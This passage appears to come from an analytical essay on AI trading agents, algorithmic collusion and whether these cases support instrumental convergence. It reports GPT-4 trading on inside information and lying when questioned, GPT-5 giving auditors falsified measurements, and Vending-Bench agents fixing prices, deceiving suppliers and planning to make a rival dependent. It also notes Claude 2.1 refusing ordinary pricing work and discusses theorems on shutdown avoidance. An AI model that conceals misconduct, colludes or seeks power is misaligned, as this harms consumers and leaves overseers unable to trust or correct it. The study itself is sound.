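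The list of permitted orders also makes high profits in a very noisy market hard to interpret. The list runs from slightly below the cartel's order to slightly above the competitive one, or from 290 to 410 units in the option example. Two programs that always chose from this list at random would earn about 68% of the extra profit that a cartel makes over competing traders. High profits there could therefore mean that the programs had learned a bias against large orders, or that they had learned hardly anything.

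Random choice can't be the whole explanation. Traders choosing at random would capture about the same share of the gap with nine traders as with two, but Dou and colleagues found that the programs' share fell as they added traders. Random choice is less likely to explain the low-noise result, because programs without a memory of the price ended up competing while using the same list.

### Why the cause matters

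A regulator who saw only profits and prices couldn't distinguish the two mechanisms, but the mechanisms call for different remedies. Limiting the programs' memory should prevent retaliation. Dou and colleagues warn that the same limit could worsen the learning bias, because simpler programs are more likely to give up on large orders too early.

Better learning should have two opposing effects, as with pricing programs. It would correct the bias against large orders but might make retaliation more reliable.

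In a draft from March 2025, Dou and colleagues argued that competition may not remove the bias, even though any firm could gain by upgrading its software. They let the programs learn how heavily to weight recent results, which affects how accurate their estimates become. The programs tended to settle on less accurate learning, in effect learning not to start an arms race, although one of them could have earned more by switching alone.

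Trading firms probably wouldn't behave this way. In the experiment, a learning process chose the setting after many rounds with the same rivals, but a firm's engineers could test a better setting in an afternoon and keep it if it made money.

The March draft also notes that the programs all used the same algorithm with the same settings, which helps both kinds of collusion but isn't necessary for either. Real firms might end up with similar software if they build on the same underlying models.

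### Is it collusion?

Aaron Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, counted 322 uses of "collusion" and its variants in the Wharton paper's 44 pages. He wrote that colluding means having a secret agreement and suggests wrongdoing. Yet the paper's abstract says that the programs had no "agreement, communication, or intent".

Brown is right about the ordinary meaning of "collusion", but Dou and colleagues define it by behaviour: traders collude if they earn more than they would under competition and each could gain in the short term, at the others' expense, by trading differently. This is close to the usual meaning of tacit collusion.

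Informed traders normally hold back to avoid moving the price, which isn't considered collusion. The competitive benchmark already allows for this, which is why the price in the first row of the option example is $108 instead of $112. Dou and colleagues measure only the restraint beyond that. In the low-noise market, this extra restraint depended on the programs' ability to respond to each other, so ordinary caution doesn't explain it.

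Brown's objection is stronger against the learning bias. A trader that places small orders because of past losses isn't cooperating with anyone, and Calvano and colleagues wouldn't call its behavior collusion either. But both mechanisms make prices less informative, and Dou told Fortune (2025) that financial regulators aim to "ensure competitiveness of the market and market efficiency" as well as stability.

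### Would it happen outside the simulation?

The economist Hao Yang, who discussed the paper at a workshop in January 2025, called it "mysterious" in slides that programs incapable of strategic reasoning behave as a theory about strategic reasoners predicts (Yang, 2025). Dou and colleagues answer that training can produce a trigger strategy without the program understanding it, because the program's estimates link each order to the price that follows and to the profits after that.

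Yang also asked whether 1,000 runs were enough, and suspected that more runs would show the programs settling into a range of strategies instead of a single one. That wouldn't undermine the average results, but it would make any particular market harder to predict. He pointed to other simulations that also found a bias towards safe choices, including one of his own in which Q-learning speculators attacked a currency less often than theory would suggest.

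His most serious question was whether anyone would train a trading program for so long. At one trading period per second, the shortest experiments would take nearly eight months and the longest more than 1,500 years. Market conditions would change long before training finished. Dou and colleagues reply that hedge funds already train such programs in simulated markets, where millions of periods pass quickly.

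That solves the problem of time, but Dou and colleagues trained the rival programs together, while competing firms would train theirs separately. Calvano's pricing programs lost most of their extra profit when they were paired with programs they hadn't trained with, so separately trained traders might have to learn to retaliate against each other in the live market. The learning bias doesn't depend on a particular partner, so a program could develop it in a simulator and still have it when it starts trading live.

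In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a paper for the European Central Bank's 2026 forum, Goldstein (2026) argues that the results should carry over to real markets better than those of experiments on people, because people may behave differently in a laboratory, whereas these programs "do not know the difference". This is true of programs that rely on a table of estimates, but it removes only one reason an experiment might mislead. In a real market, the programs would still face different rivals, different amounts of noise and less certain information.

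Goldstein and Yang also draw different lessons for policy. Yang takes the match with theory as good news, because policies based on that theory should remain largely valid. Goldstein points out that regulators have relied on evidence of communication or intent, which these programs wouldn't leave. Both can be right, because rules about how a market is organized may still work when there are no incriminating messages to find.

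### Programs that plan a bubble

The same three economists have since studied a more damaging kind of coordination. It harms positive-feedback investors, who buy because a price has been rising and sell because it has been falling. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) introduced the research to a wider audience in October.

Dou (2026), in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, describes a market with investors who follow price trends, a few informed speculators, and arbitrageurs with limited means who trade against mispricing. The speculators can buy together after good news, push the price above the asset's value, and sell to the trend followers. They can do the reverse after bad news.

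Inflating a bubble together is harder to coordinate than restraint. Suppose good news raises an asset's value from $100 to $110, and the speculators and their followers push the price to $120. Each speculator would now like to sell just before the others, so a plan to sell gradually together may fail at this point. And if one of them spoils the plan early, before the bubble is large, the others can do little to punish it.

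When positive-feedback trading was strong, the programs nevertheless learned to do it without communicating. Dou says they used "compounded price-trigger rules", which Goldstein describes as similar to the earlier triggers but more complex. As a result, prices rose more than the news justified, then fell sharply after the programs sold in coordination. Prices became more volatile and less accurate.

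These programs had a planning module that helped them anticipate how an order would later change the market. Goldstein calls the earlier programs "reactive" because they only adjust to past results, and reports that they didn't produce the same price path. Planning helps because the first step, buying above the asset's value, makes sense only as preparation for the last step.

Mizuta's and Byrd's programs each manipulated a market alone, without a planning module. The new result is that several competing programs can manipulate a market together. As in the earlier simulations, the exploited traders never learn, but that may be more realistic here, since new investors could replace those who stop chasing prices.

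In slides for the same forum, Goldstein (2026) adds that, according to an early theoretical analysis, people may keep an advantage over AI traders in many cases because they can have information that isn't in market data.

### The five questions

All of these traders learned the harmful behaviour while optimizing profit. Their designers set up the conditions for it, including identical software, a memory of the last price and, in the later study, the ability to plan.

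Retaliation and bubbles helped the programs meet their objective, which was profit. The learning bias is an odd case because each program would have earned more by correcting its own mistake alone, but less if its rivals had also corrected theirs. From the public's point of view, the objective was misspecified in every version because it left out accurate and stable prices.

Trading less or creating a bubble would not help a program whose goal was to make prices accurate. Retaliation could serve a wider range of goals, as with pricing programs, but every informed trader in these experiments had profit as its goal.

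None of the programs resisted correction by the people running them. When researchers forced one program to trade more aggressively, its rival responded in a way that made this costly, and trading was nearly back to normal two periods later. The rival was reacting to a price, however, and an unlucky noise order could trigger the same reaction. Deleting that price from the programs' memory ended the collusion.

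## Language-model agents that trade and set prices

The Q-learning traders learned everything about their market by trial and error. A language model's training text already covers cartels, price wars and insider-trading law, so an agent built on one can use an experienced trader's tactics, honest or dishonest, from its first order. The agent also writes out reasons for its decisions, and if it has an email account, it can contact its rivals.

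The reasons that language-model agents write for their decisions are useful to researchers if they are accurate. But training on human text makes it harder to tell where a tactic came from, because an agent that appears to have worked out how to form a cartel may be imitating one described in that text.

### Two sellers running on GPT-4

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put language models into the two-seller market that Calvano and colleagues had used for Q-learning. They first tested which of five models could price competently as a monopolist. Only GPT-4 found the most profitable price in all three runs. Claude 2.1 failed two of its three runs by refusing to continue, in one case because its advice might "take advantage of consumers".

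In the main experiment, two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods. Before each decision, an agent received its costs, a rough price ceiling, the results of the last 100 periods and the notes it wrote in the previous period. It wasn't given the demand formula or told that its rival was a program. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

Fish and colleagues instructed every agent to maximize long-run profit and explore different strategies. In one version of the prompt, the profit warning, they added that the agent "should not take actions which undermine profitability". In the other, the undercutting reminder, they added that charging less than a competitor usually increases sales. They ran each version 21 times. The table gives averages for the last 50 periods, with sales multiplied by 100. Profit gain is defined as before, where 0% is competition and 100% is a perfect cartel.

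| Agents | Price | Profit per seller | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | 1.47 | 22.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4, undercutting reminder | 1.69 | 28.6 | 55% |
| GPT-4, undercutting reminder and a preference for early profit | 1.69 | 28.3 | 52% |
| GPT-4, profit warning | Higher, sometimes above 1.92 | Close to 33.8 | Close to 100% |
| GPT-5.2, profit warning | 1.79 | 27.2 | 43% |
| Monopoly benchmark | 1.92 | 33.8 | 100% |

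The agents reached these prices within 300 periods, which is under two weeks if sellers change prices hourly. The objection that Q-learning agents learn to collude too slowly to matter therefore doesn't apply to them.

A sentence or two of instructions made a large difference to the agents' prices. The profit warning isn't quite neutral, since an agent could take it as advice against cutting prices. But even the agents reminded about undercutting kept their prices well above the competitive level.

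In the third row of results, GPT-4's prices barely changed when Fish and colleagues told it that profit now is always preferable to profit later. This is odd because sellers who care less about the future should compete harder, as Q-learning programs with a low discount factor did. GPT-4's notes were 1.7 times as likely to discuss price wars. Fish and colleagues speculate that mentioning the future, even to play it down, led the model to write more about it. The instruction also didn't specify how strongly to prefer early profit, so it still allowed a patient strategy.

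When an agent with the profit warning faced one with the undercutting reminder, both charged more than the competitive price, but the one with the reminder charged less and earned more. A firm could therefore lose business to a rival because of a harmless-looking phrase in its instructions.

Fish and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 in February 2026 and found that it also kept prices high. Its average profit gain was lower than GPT-4's with the same instruction, partly because a few runs went badly. The median profit was 29.2, a gain of about 60%. OpenAI has since released newer models, so this result doesn't show what the latest ones would do.

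Wording had a similar effect on bidding agents. In a simulated auction where two agents valued an item equally, those reminded that lower bids mean higher profits bid well below its value and each earned 11.5% of that value. Agents reminded that higher bids win more often earned 0.6%.

### What the agents' notes reveal

The pricing agents' notes contained 88,419 sentences, of which 239 mentioned a price war. Of these, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding a price war than to starting one, and about 60% came from agents with the profit warning.

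A model's stated reasons may not be what determines its output. To test this, Fish and colleagues went back to early periods of finished runs, replaced an agent's notes with a single sentence about avoiding price wars, and had it choose a price again. On average it charged 0.039 more than it had originally. Sentences in favour of undercutting lowered the price by 0.038. Replacing the notes also deleted everything else in them, but the deletion alone can't explain why the two kinds of sentence moved prices in opposite directions.

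So the notes do influence prices, but it is less clear how much of the high pricing they account for, since 0.039 is under a fifth of the gap between the competitive price and 1.69.

The evidence that the agents punished each other is weaker. After a rival cut its price by 0.10, an agent with the profit warning charged about 0.01 less in the next period, and one with the undercutting reminder charged about 0.002 less. Fish and colleagues describe this as consistent with a scheme of rewards and punishments. But under the market's demand formula, a seller with no intent to punish would cut its price by about 0.04 just to maximize its profit against the rival's last price. These averages could hide an occasional harsh response, but they don't show that retaliation was strong enough to deter price cuts.

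A shopkeeper who wanted to avoid collusion might ask the model about it first. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it replied that it wouldn't and that price-fixing is illegal and unethical.

### Inside information and a false report

In November 2023, the safety organization Apollo Research presented a simulation at Britain's AI Safety Summit in which GPT-4 acted as an investment manager for an imaginary company. According to The Blaze's summary of a Business Insider report, the model traded on inside information even though it had been told this was illegal, then lied about it when questioned. Fortune (2023) reported that Apollo wanted to develop tests to catch such deception before companies released a model.

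The demonstration showed that a model could commit misconduct and conceal it in a situation that researchers designed. It couldn't show how often this would happen in ordinary use, and the model, GPT-4, is now several generations old.

Later models did better in Apollo's tests, which cover deception in general, not just trading. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* found that GPT-5 deceived less often than o3, an earlier OpenAI model. GPT-5 still sometimes gave auditors falsified measurements to avoid regulatory violations, and the goals in its instructions significantly affected its behavior. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports that in March 2026, GPT-5.4 had low rates of covert deception, similar to those of its two predecessors.

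Experiments in which agents can lose money are less reassuring. In *Claude Coke*, Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues (2026) had agents run small simulated businesses, many of which went bankrupt. Pressure to recover losses changed which tools the agents chose, often in favour of harmful ones. The team repeated the tests in December 2026 with 16 newer models. Like the trader in *Learning Unfair Trading*, the agents chose harmful options they could find in the experiment and did not have to invent them.

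### Price agreements between vending machines

Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI agents, has run the longest series of tests in which models can make deals with each other. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. Its score is the money in its bank account at the end. In the "Arena" version, several models run machines at the same location and can email each other.

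Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, made just over $8,000 on average. Fish and colleagues cite Andon Labs' account of the model as an example of agents colluding by communicating. Andon Labs' later accounts are mixed.

| Tested in 2026 | Models | Price agreements |
|---|---|---|
| May | Opus 4.8 | Joined cartels, but less than earlier Claude models |
| June | Fable 5, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Only Fable 5 initiated collusion |
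| July | Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 | Agreed on a minimum price, then broke the agreement |
| September | Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | None |

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described Opus 4.8 as a step forward in alignment and a step back in performance. Fable 5, the next major Claude model, reversed some of the alignment improvement. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, two equally collusive models would differ by at least that much about one time in ten.

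Fable 5 also planned to make a competitor depend on it for wholesale stock, so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. Andon Labs described this as a return of "power-seeking". The plan was also a plausible way to make money, which was Fable 5's task.

The July agreement collapsed almost immediately. All three models were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15, promising that everyone would sell out at a profit, and then cut its own price to $2.14. A Ukrainian summary of the same story, *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), adds that Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight.

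Opus 5 sent Sol an angry email but declined to report the price cut to the simulated management, on the grounds that it was competitive and not fraudulent. When Opus 5 matched the $2.14 price, Sol complained to management and demanded a fine or disqualification. Management answered every message by saying it might or might not take action, and it never did.

Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the models began coordinating after learning that their machines would compete on a busy San Francisco street. An explicit proposal to fix prices would be illegal between real firms in many countries, and the emails would be strong evidence for a prosecutor. In that respect, these agents are easier to regulate than Q-learning programs, which leave no messages. But the agents in the pricing experiment kept prices high without sending any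 messages.

The September models made no price agreements, but all three deceived their suppliers, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). GPT-6 Sol, for example, kept goods it hadn't paid for. It also won three of the four Arena games, so a model could win without colluding. Four games are too few to show that these models don't collude. A model that colluded in a third of its games, as Opus 4.8 did in the other simulations, would play four games without colluding about 20% of the time.

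The simulation may encourage some of this behaviour, since Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* says the simulation includes suppliers that try to take advantage of the agent. *Vending-Bench 2* also cites an estimate that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000 a year. The best model on Andon Labs' September leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra, averaged about $15,500. The models are therefore missing many legitimate ways to make money, whatever they gain from illegitimate ones.

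Real businesses have been harder still for agents. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes agents setting the prices in seven physical vending machines at the offices of AI and related companies. In a newer test, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models come up with their own online businesses and try to make a profit from real customers. One of these businesses, Same Day Funeral Programs, had made two sales and lost $503.

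### Agents in customers' accounts

Consumer trading agents spread quickly in 2026. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) lists launches by the brokers Public on 31 March, Robinhood on 27 May and SoFi in late June. Robinhood began with shares and soon added options. It treats the agents that customers connect as third-party tools, which it says it doesn't control, supervise or audit. Customers bear all the risk of the trades.

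On 23 June, seven Democratic members of Congress, led by Foster and Sherman (2026), wrote to the SEC about these disclaimers. They requested answers by 31 July to 13 questions, including whether a broker keeps its usual legal duties when a customer uses an outside agent, when an agent's developer would have to register as a broker or adviser, and what happens if an agent acts on a false rumour. Regulators could fine Knight and Citigroup, whose own software or staff had placed the orders, but when a customer connects an outside agent, the customer, the broker and the developer could each blame one of the others.

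Alex Svanevik, who runs the cryptocurrency data firm Nansen, predicted in Ang's *Who's trading your crypto?* (2026) that trading through agents would be the norm by 2028.

Professional firms have been more cautious. In a June 2026 speech to central bankers, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, though this could change quickly (*Agents of change*, Breeden, 2026). *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* (Lyudvig, 2026) reported that by late November nearly half of the firms in one survey had generative AI in production, but with limited autonomy.

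The traders interviewed for *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) thought the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships would keep them in work for a while. They have an obvious interest in that conclusion. *AI could shrink trader roles* quotes a different calculation from people who might replace traders with agents, in which eight agents, an AI engineer and a risk manager take the place of ten traders.

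Two papers from November 2026 suggest that language-model agents don't trade well. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) separates the return an agent gets from being invested in a rising market (beta) from anything it adds by choosing well (alpha). No run had a statistically significant alpha, and a simple rule that followed price trends made more money than any of the agents. The agents bought the stocks with the best news, but good news didn't predict higher returns.

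*The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (2026) points out that a model tested on past events may remember what happened to a company's shares. The paper therefore compares agents' decisions with and without the company's name, on events from before and after the end of each model's training data. The agents' only advantage came from memory. On earnings announcements, there was no statistically significant difference between the agent and any of five simpler methods, such as always buying.

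Besides hiding a program's effect on prices, historical tests can therefore make a poor language-model trader look like a good one.

### The same headline, the same sale

Agents that trade badly can still move a market if many of them do so at once. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* tested three models in the same situations, varying the recent price change, whether there was a headline, and whether the agent's position was already losing money. All three models sold their entire position in response to the headline.

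Without the headline, the models behaved quite differently from one another. OpenAI's Luna never traded. If DeepSeek was already losing money, it sold after a 6% fall in 89% of cases, while Gemini often bought after a fall if it had only just opened the position. A regulator who watched these models on quiet days might conclude that customers' agents were usefully diverse. The tests covered isolated decisions, so they don't show how far prices would fall, but a large number of such sellers would resemble the stop orders of 2010.

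Central banks have begun to study language-model traders in a simulated market. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, is running Project Logos with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. According to BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), language models act as portfolio managers, and researchers compare their decisions with those of managers that follow fixed rules. The comparison matters because herding long predates language models. The portfolio insurers of 1987, who followed fixed rules, also sold together.

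A poster for BIS's *Project Logos* lists five aims, including finding out what makes the agents' decisions alike, how stress amplifies the similarity, and which interventions change it. The partners plan to produce a working prototype and a report. The project was still under way when BIS updated its page in June 2026.

### Discovered or remembered?

Language-model agents optimize in a looser sense than Q-learning programs do. The pricing experiment never retrained GPT-4. The model received its results as text, wrote a plan and chose a price, and any improvement came from its notes and the market history.

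It's hard to tell where the harmful behaviour came from. Mizuta's search started from random lists of trades, so it can't have copied pump-and-dump from anyone. GPT-5.6 Sol's minimum price could easily be a standard business tactic from its training text. The models were also told to make more money than their competitors and given each other's email addresses, and the simulation never enforced any rules. Fish and colleagues think it plausible that models learn to price this way partly from public documents about collusion, including court cases and papers like their own. If so, prosecuting cartels would add to the material later models learn from.

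Most of the misconduct served the goal of making money, though prices above the monopoly level did not. The goal often left out other people's interests, which makes these cases misspecification. The insider trade is harder to classify because GPT-4 had been told that such trades were illegal. If that counts as an instruction not to make them, the model malfunctioned.

Misleading a supervisor or gaining control over a competitor's supplies could help agents with many different goals, whereas a minimum price helps only sellers. These cases are therefore closer to Bostrom's list than anything the earlier programs did, although every trading and vending agent here had a financial goal.

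The simulated management never stepped in, so the vending agents had no real oversight to resist. GPT-4's false report in 2023 counts as resisting correction because it hid the trade from the people who could have acted on it. GPT-5's deception of its auditors, in a test unrelated to trading, also counts. Neither case shows that the model worked out for itself why concealment would be useful, because the training text of any large language model contains many examples of people who break a rule and then lie about it.

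## Whether the cases support instrumental convergence

The table sets the eight cases against the five questions. The last two columns matter most for instrumental convergence.

| Case | Optimizing? | Who or what chose the harmful behaviour? | Served the objective? | Would serve very different objectives? | Resisted correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | No | Nobody | No | No | No |
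| Flash crash of 2010 | Perhaps some programs | People chose the rules, nobody chose the crash | Not the fund's | Limiting risk would | No |
| Spoofing | No | People | Yes, until the authorities caught them | Only for other traders | Sarao did, his program didn't |
| Simulated manipulators | Yes | Mostly a search or learning process | Yes | Nobody tested it | No |
| Simulated pricing programs | Yes | A learning process | Partly | Retaliation might | No |
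| German petrol stations | Probably | Unknown | Yes, if the software raised margins | Unknown | No sign of it |
| Simulated stock traders | Yes | A learning process | Mostly | Retaliation might | No |
| Language-model agents | Loosely | Unclear | Mostly | Concealment and control over rivals might | GPT-4 hid a trade in a simulation |

### Tactics nobody asked for

The best argument that the cases support instrumental convergence comes from the learning programs. Their designers made profit the only goal, and the programs learned to use pump-and-dump schemes, false bids and retaliation because these were profitable.

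Instrumental convergence requires that capable systems find useful intermediate steps that nobody specified, and that the same steps help with many different goals. The simulations are good evidence for the first requirement. The programs used several learning methods in several markets, so the result doesn't depend on one odd algorithm, and none of the programs needed to understand what manipulation was. If a program that stores what it has learned in a table of a few thousand numbers can learn to retaliate because retaliating increases its reward, a more capable program with more freedom might learn to enlarge its account or avoid interruptions, provided those also increase its reward.

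### Hall's two traders

In 2024, Hall made a more specific prediction about two hypothetical neural networks, called Val and Flo, that trade for profit. Val estimates what an asset is worth, buys when it is cheap and sells when it is expensive. Flo predicts what other traders are about to do. If Flo predicts heavy selling, it will sell an asset that is already cheap and push the price further from its fair value.

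A sudden change in supply and demand hurts Val, whose estimates come from calmer times, but Flo can profit from it because traders in trouble are predictable. Training rewards Flo for profit, so it learns to exploit these episodes. Since its own trades move prices, it could also learn to make the episodes bigger or more frequent. Hall argued that, at the extreme, Flo might learn that an unstable market is the most profitable kind and amplify any shock. This incentive might not show on ordinary days. Human traders already have the same incentive, which Britain's rules against market abuse are meant to counter.

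Hall called this a thought experiment and said he saw nothing like it in the market at the time. The simulations by Dou, Goldstein and Ji have since given it some support. Their planning programs inflated bubbles and then sold to trend followers, causing the instability they profited from, as Flo would. But the trend followers in those simulations never learned, unlike the opponents Flo would face.

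In October 2025 Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank of England currently saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets, as Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* (2025). In November 2026 he warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of offers that other traders depend on, according to Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026). Two weeks later the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), which sets out the view of Hall's committee, added that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them. These warnings are about what could happen, and none describes a real trading agent that learned to cause a crash.

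Hall's colleague Sarah Breeden warned of a simpler risk in June 2026. She said agents "could amplify volatility in stress" if they all respond in the same way to similar prompts, according to The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns* (2026). The agents would not need to learn that crashes are profitable for this to happen. The stop orders of 2010 amplified a fall without gaining anything from it.

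Even if Hall is right about Flo, instability isn't a convergent goal. Flo and Val both trade to make money, but instability helps Flo and ruins Val. Both could benefit from more capital, better data and a faster connection, which are much closer to the items on Bostrom's list.

### One goal, shared by nearly everyone

Nearly all the learning programs had profit as their goal, so the tactics they share can't show that agents with different goals would converge. A few experiments did vary the goal slightly. Calvano's pricing programs set much lower prices when they gave little weight to future profit, which fits Bostrom's caveat that the goal must extend into the future. Cartea's market maker spoofed more often when it was less risk-averse. Because these fairly small changes made a large difference to the programs' tactics, we should be cautious about predicting what programs with entirely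 different goals would do.

The programs' pursuit of money isn't evidence of instrumental convergence either, because making money was their assigned objective. Of these programs, Fable 5 came closest to seeking a resource it had not been told to value when it planned to make a competitor dependent on it for wholesale stock, but its task was also to make money.

None of the programs that traded real money in these cases resisted being shut down. The only example of resistance from a trading agent is GPT-4's false report about insider trading, which it made while working for a fictional company.

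### Were the programs too weak to tell?

A supporter of the thesis can reply that most of these programs couldn't have resisted shutdown even if the thesis is true. To avoid shutdown on purpose, a program needs a goal that shutdown would frustrate, a way to anticipate the shutdown, and an action that would prevent it. The simulated pricing programs, for example, could only set prices.

This is a good reply, and it means the lack of resistance is very weak evidence against the thesis. It also limits how much these programs can support the thesis, because a program too simple to look for a way around its off switch cannot show what a capable agent would do about one.

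Another reply is that markets may produce the same results without foresight. Hall describes how capital moves to whichever traders perform best, while the others run out of money and leave. Suppose a firm runs 20 programs and one of them happens to exploit other traders. It earns the most, so the firm gives it more capital and copies it to other desks, even though the program never sought resources or copies of itself.

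In convergent evolution, unrelated species independently develop a feature such as flight. A similar process could make exploitative programs common even if none of them can plan. But Bostrom's thesis is about intelligent agents that pursue a means because they can tell it is useful, so this process would produce a similar danger in a different way.

Selection of this kind also seems less likely to favour programs that resist shutdown than programs that exploit other traders. Exploiting other traders makes money for the firm, whereas a program that is hard to turn off can bankrupt it, as nearly happened to Knight. Concealment is a more worrying possibility. In Byrd's experiment, training favoured any strategy that made money and scored low on the spoofing detector, and a firm that kept whichever programs its compliance software didn't flag would be selecting in a similar way.

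### How much each case should change one's mind

A likelihood ratio gives a rough way to compare the evidence. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Then

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that capable agents with very different goals would seek the same resources and avoid shutdown. The odds are then 30 to 70, or about 0.43. The percentages below are illustrative guesses, and the last row is hypothetical.

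| Evidence | Probability if true | Probability if false | Likelihood ratio | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A broker's software runs out of control, as at Knight | 95% | 95% | 1.0 | 30% |
| Simple trading programs don't resist being stopped | 98% | 100% | 0.98 | Just under 30% |
| A learning program discovers manipulation because it is profitable | 90% | 75% | 1.2 | 34% |
| Programs with very different goals all try to avoid being stopped | 50% | 10% | 5.0 | 68% |

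The Knight Capital failure isn't evidence for or against instrumental convergence, because the reused flag and the missed server would have caused the same disaster whether or not the claim is true. The learned strategy is weak evidence for it. If learning systems couldn't find tactics that nobody gave them, the claim would be much less plausible, so their success rules out one way it could have been wrong. But we would expect optimizers to find loopholes even if the claim were false, given examples like the robot arm that flipped a Lego block to earn its reward, so the likelihood ratio can't be much above one.

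Multiplying the likelihood ratios from many experiments would overstate the evidence, because many of the pricing studies used the same two-seller market and the same learning method. Six independent results with a ratio of 1.2 each would raise the belief from 30% to 56%, but when studies overlap this much, the sixth adds much less than the first did. Studies that find high prices for some reason other than retaliation might add nothing.

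Readers who disagree with these guesses can substitute their own. But to treat the learned strategies as strong evidence for instrumental convergence, they would have to think that profit-seeking programs would rarely find profitable manipulation if instrumental convergence were false, which is hard to believe.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

The trading cases can't settle whether instrumental convergence occurs, so the argument for it has to rely more on mathematics. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* that in many simple environments, the best strategy for most goals is to keep options open and avoid shutdown.

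They model the world as a finite set of states. In each state the agent picks an action, which determines the next state or the probabilities of several. A reward function assigns a number to every state, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns the most reward possible. The power of a state is, roughly, how well an agent starting there could do on average across many different reward functions:

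power = ((1 − *γ*) / *γ*) × average of (best achievable total − reward in the current state)

Here *γ* is the discount factor. The formula leaves out the current state's reward because the agent can no longer affect it, and the fraction in front turns a total over time into something like an average per step.

Suppose a program's run can end in four ways: someone switches it off, or it stays on and settles permanently into holding cash, shares or bonds. The program maximizes only its long-run average reward. There are 24 ways to assign four different values, such as 1, 2, 3 and 4, to these endings, and "switched off" gets the highest value in only six of them. In the other 18, or 75%, the best policy is to stay on.

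The states with more options also have more power. If each ending's reward is drawn at random between 0 and 1, a program that is switched off gets an average reward of 1/2, while one that stays on can choose the best of three endings and get an average of 3/4.

The general proof uses the same kind of rearrangement. Suppose the endings available after one action include a copy of those available after another. Then for every reward function that favours the smaller set, swapping the rewards gives one that favours the larger set. At least half the rearrangements must therefore favour the larger set or be indifferent. Turner and colleagues apply this to the video game Pac-Man, where avoiding an immediate death is better under most possible reward functions, even though most of them have nothing to do with the usual score.

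The theorem explains why avoiding shutdown needn't involve fear or a survival instinct. But it covers only optimal policies in finite environments. Turner and colleagues note that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments, though they expect the main conclusions to carry over. They conjecture, but don't prove, that optimal agents would accumulate resources at others' expense, and they say researchers don't yet formally understand when power-seeking takes power away from others.

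Gaining more power isn't always worth the effort. Turner's later *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example in which one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, yet the first is optimal with probability only 1/3. Similarly, a long road that reaches three towns offers more options than a short road that reaches two of them, but if each town is equally likely to be the best destination, two-thirds of drivers should take the short road.

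The theorem applies poorly to trading programs. It compares actions the agent can take, and a program that can only send and cancel orders has no action that keeps it switched on. The pricing programs also weren't optimal, since nearly all of them could have earned more with a better plan, and nobody chose their goal at random. A firm that wants to know whether the goal of profit makes it worthwhile to avoid shutdown should study that goal, because knowing that 75% of other goals would doesn't help much.

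### What the critics object to

The 75% also depends on how one describes the endings. Suppose the program's goal concerns the market price, which can end up high, low or unchanged after someone switches the program off. Shutdown then counts as three endings instead of one. With three endings on each side, only half the assignments favour staying on. Treating shutdown as a single ending makes sense if nothing after shutdown affects the agent's reward, but it makes less sense if the agent's goal depends on what happens in the world afterwards.

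In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and asks what rationality alone would lead her to do. Her desires are about whole ways the world could be, and they are drawn at random from all possible desires. If Sia has *n* options and is more than 1/*n* likely to choose one of them, Gallow counts her as biased towards it. This is a weak standard, because an option can meet it even if she will probably choose something else.

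Gallow finds that Sia tends to prefer choices that leave less to chance, preserve her desires and give her more choices later. Preserving desires is on Bostrom's list. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, better technology or becoming smarter. The bias towards having more choices later can favour survival in a particular decision, but it isn't a general bias towards survival.

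Gallow also objects to a step in Bostrom's reasoning, arguing that something can be valuable to have without being rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many goals, but he doesn't try to become one because trying would take too much time and might not work. If Sia's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources would delay the delivery.

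This objection applies to trading. A larger credit line would help most trading programs, but a program that tried to get one might lose time, pay fees or alert the compliance department. Some people have suggested to Gallow that such costs would be low for a superintelligence. He replies that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so this assumes something about its desires. His reply is reasonable when the desires are unknown, but for a program whose goal is profit, we can estimate many of the costs in money. If they are small, the objection is much weaker.

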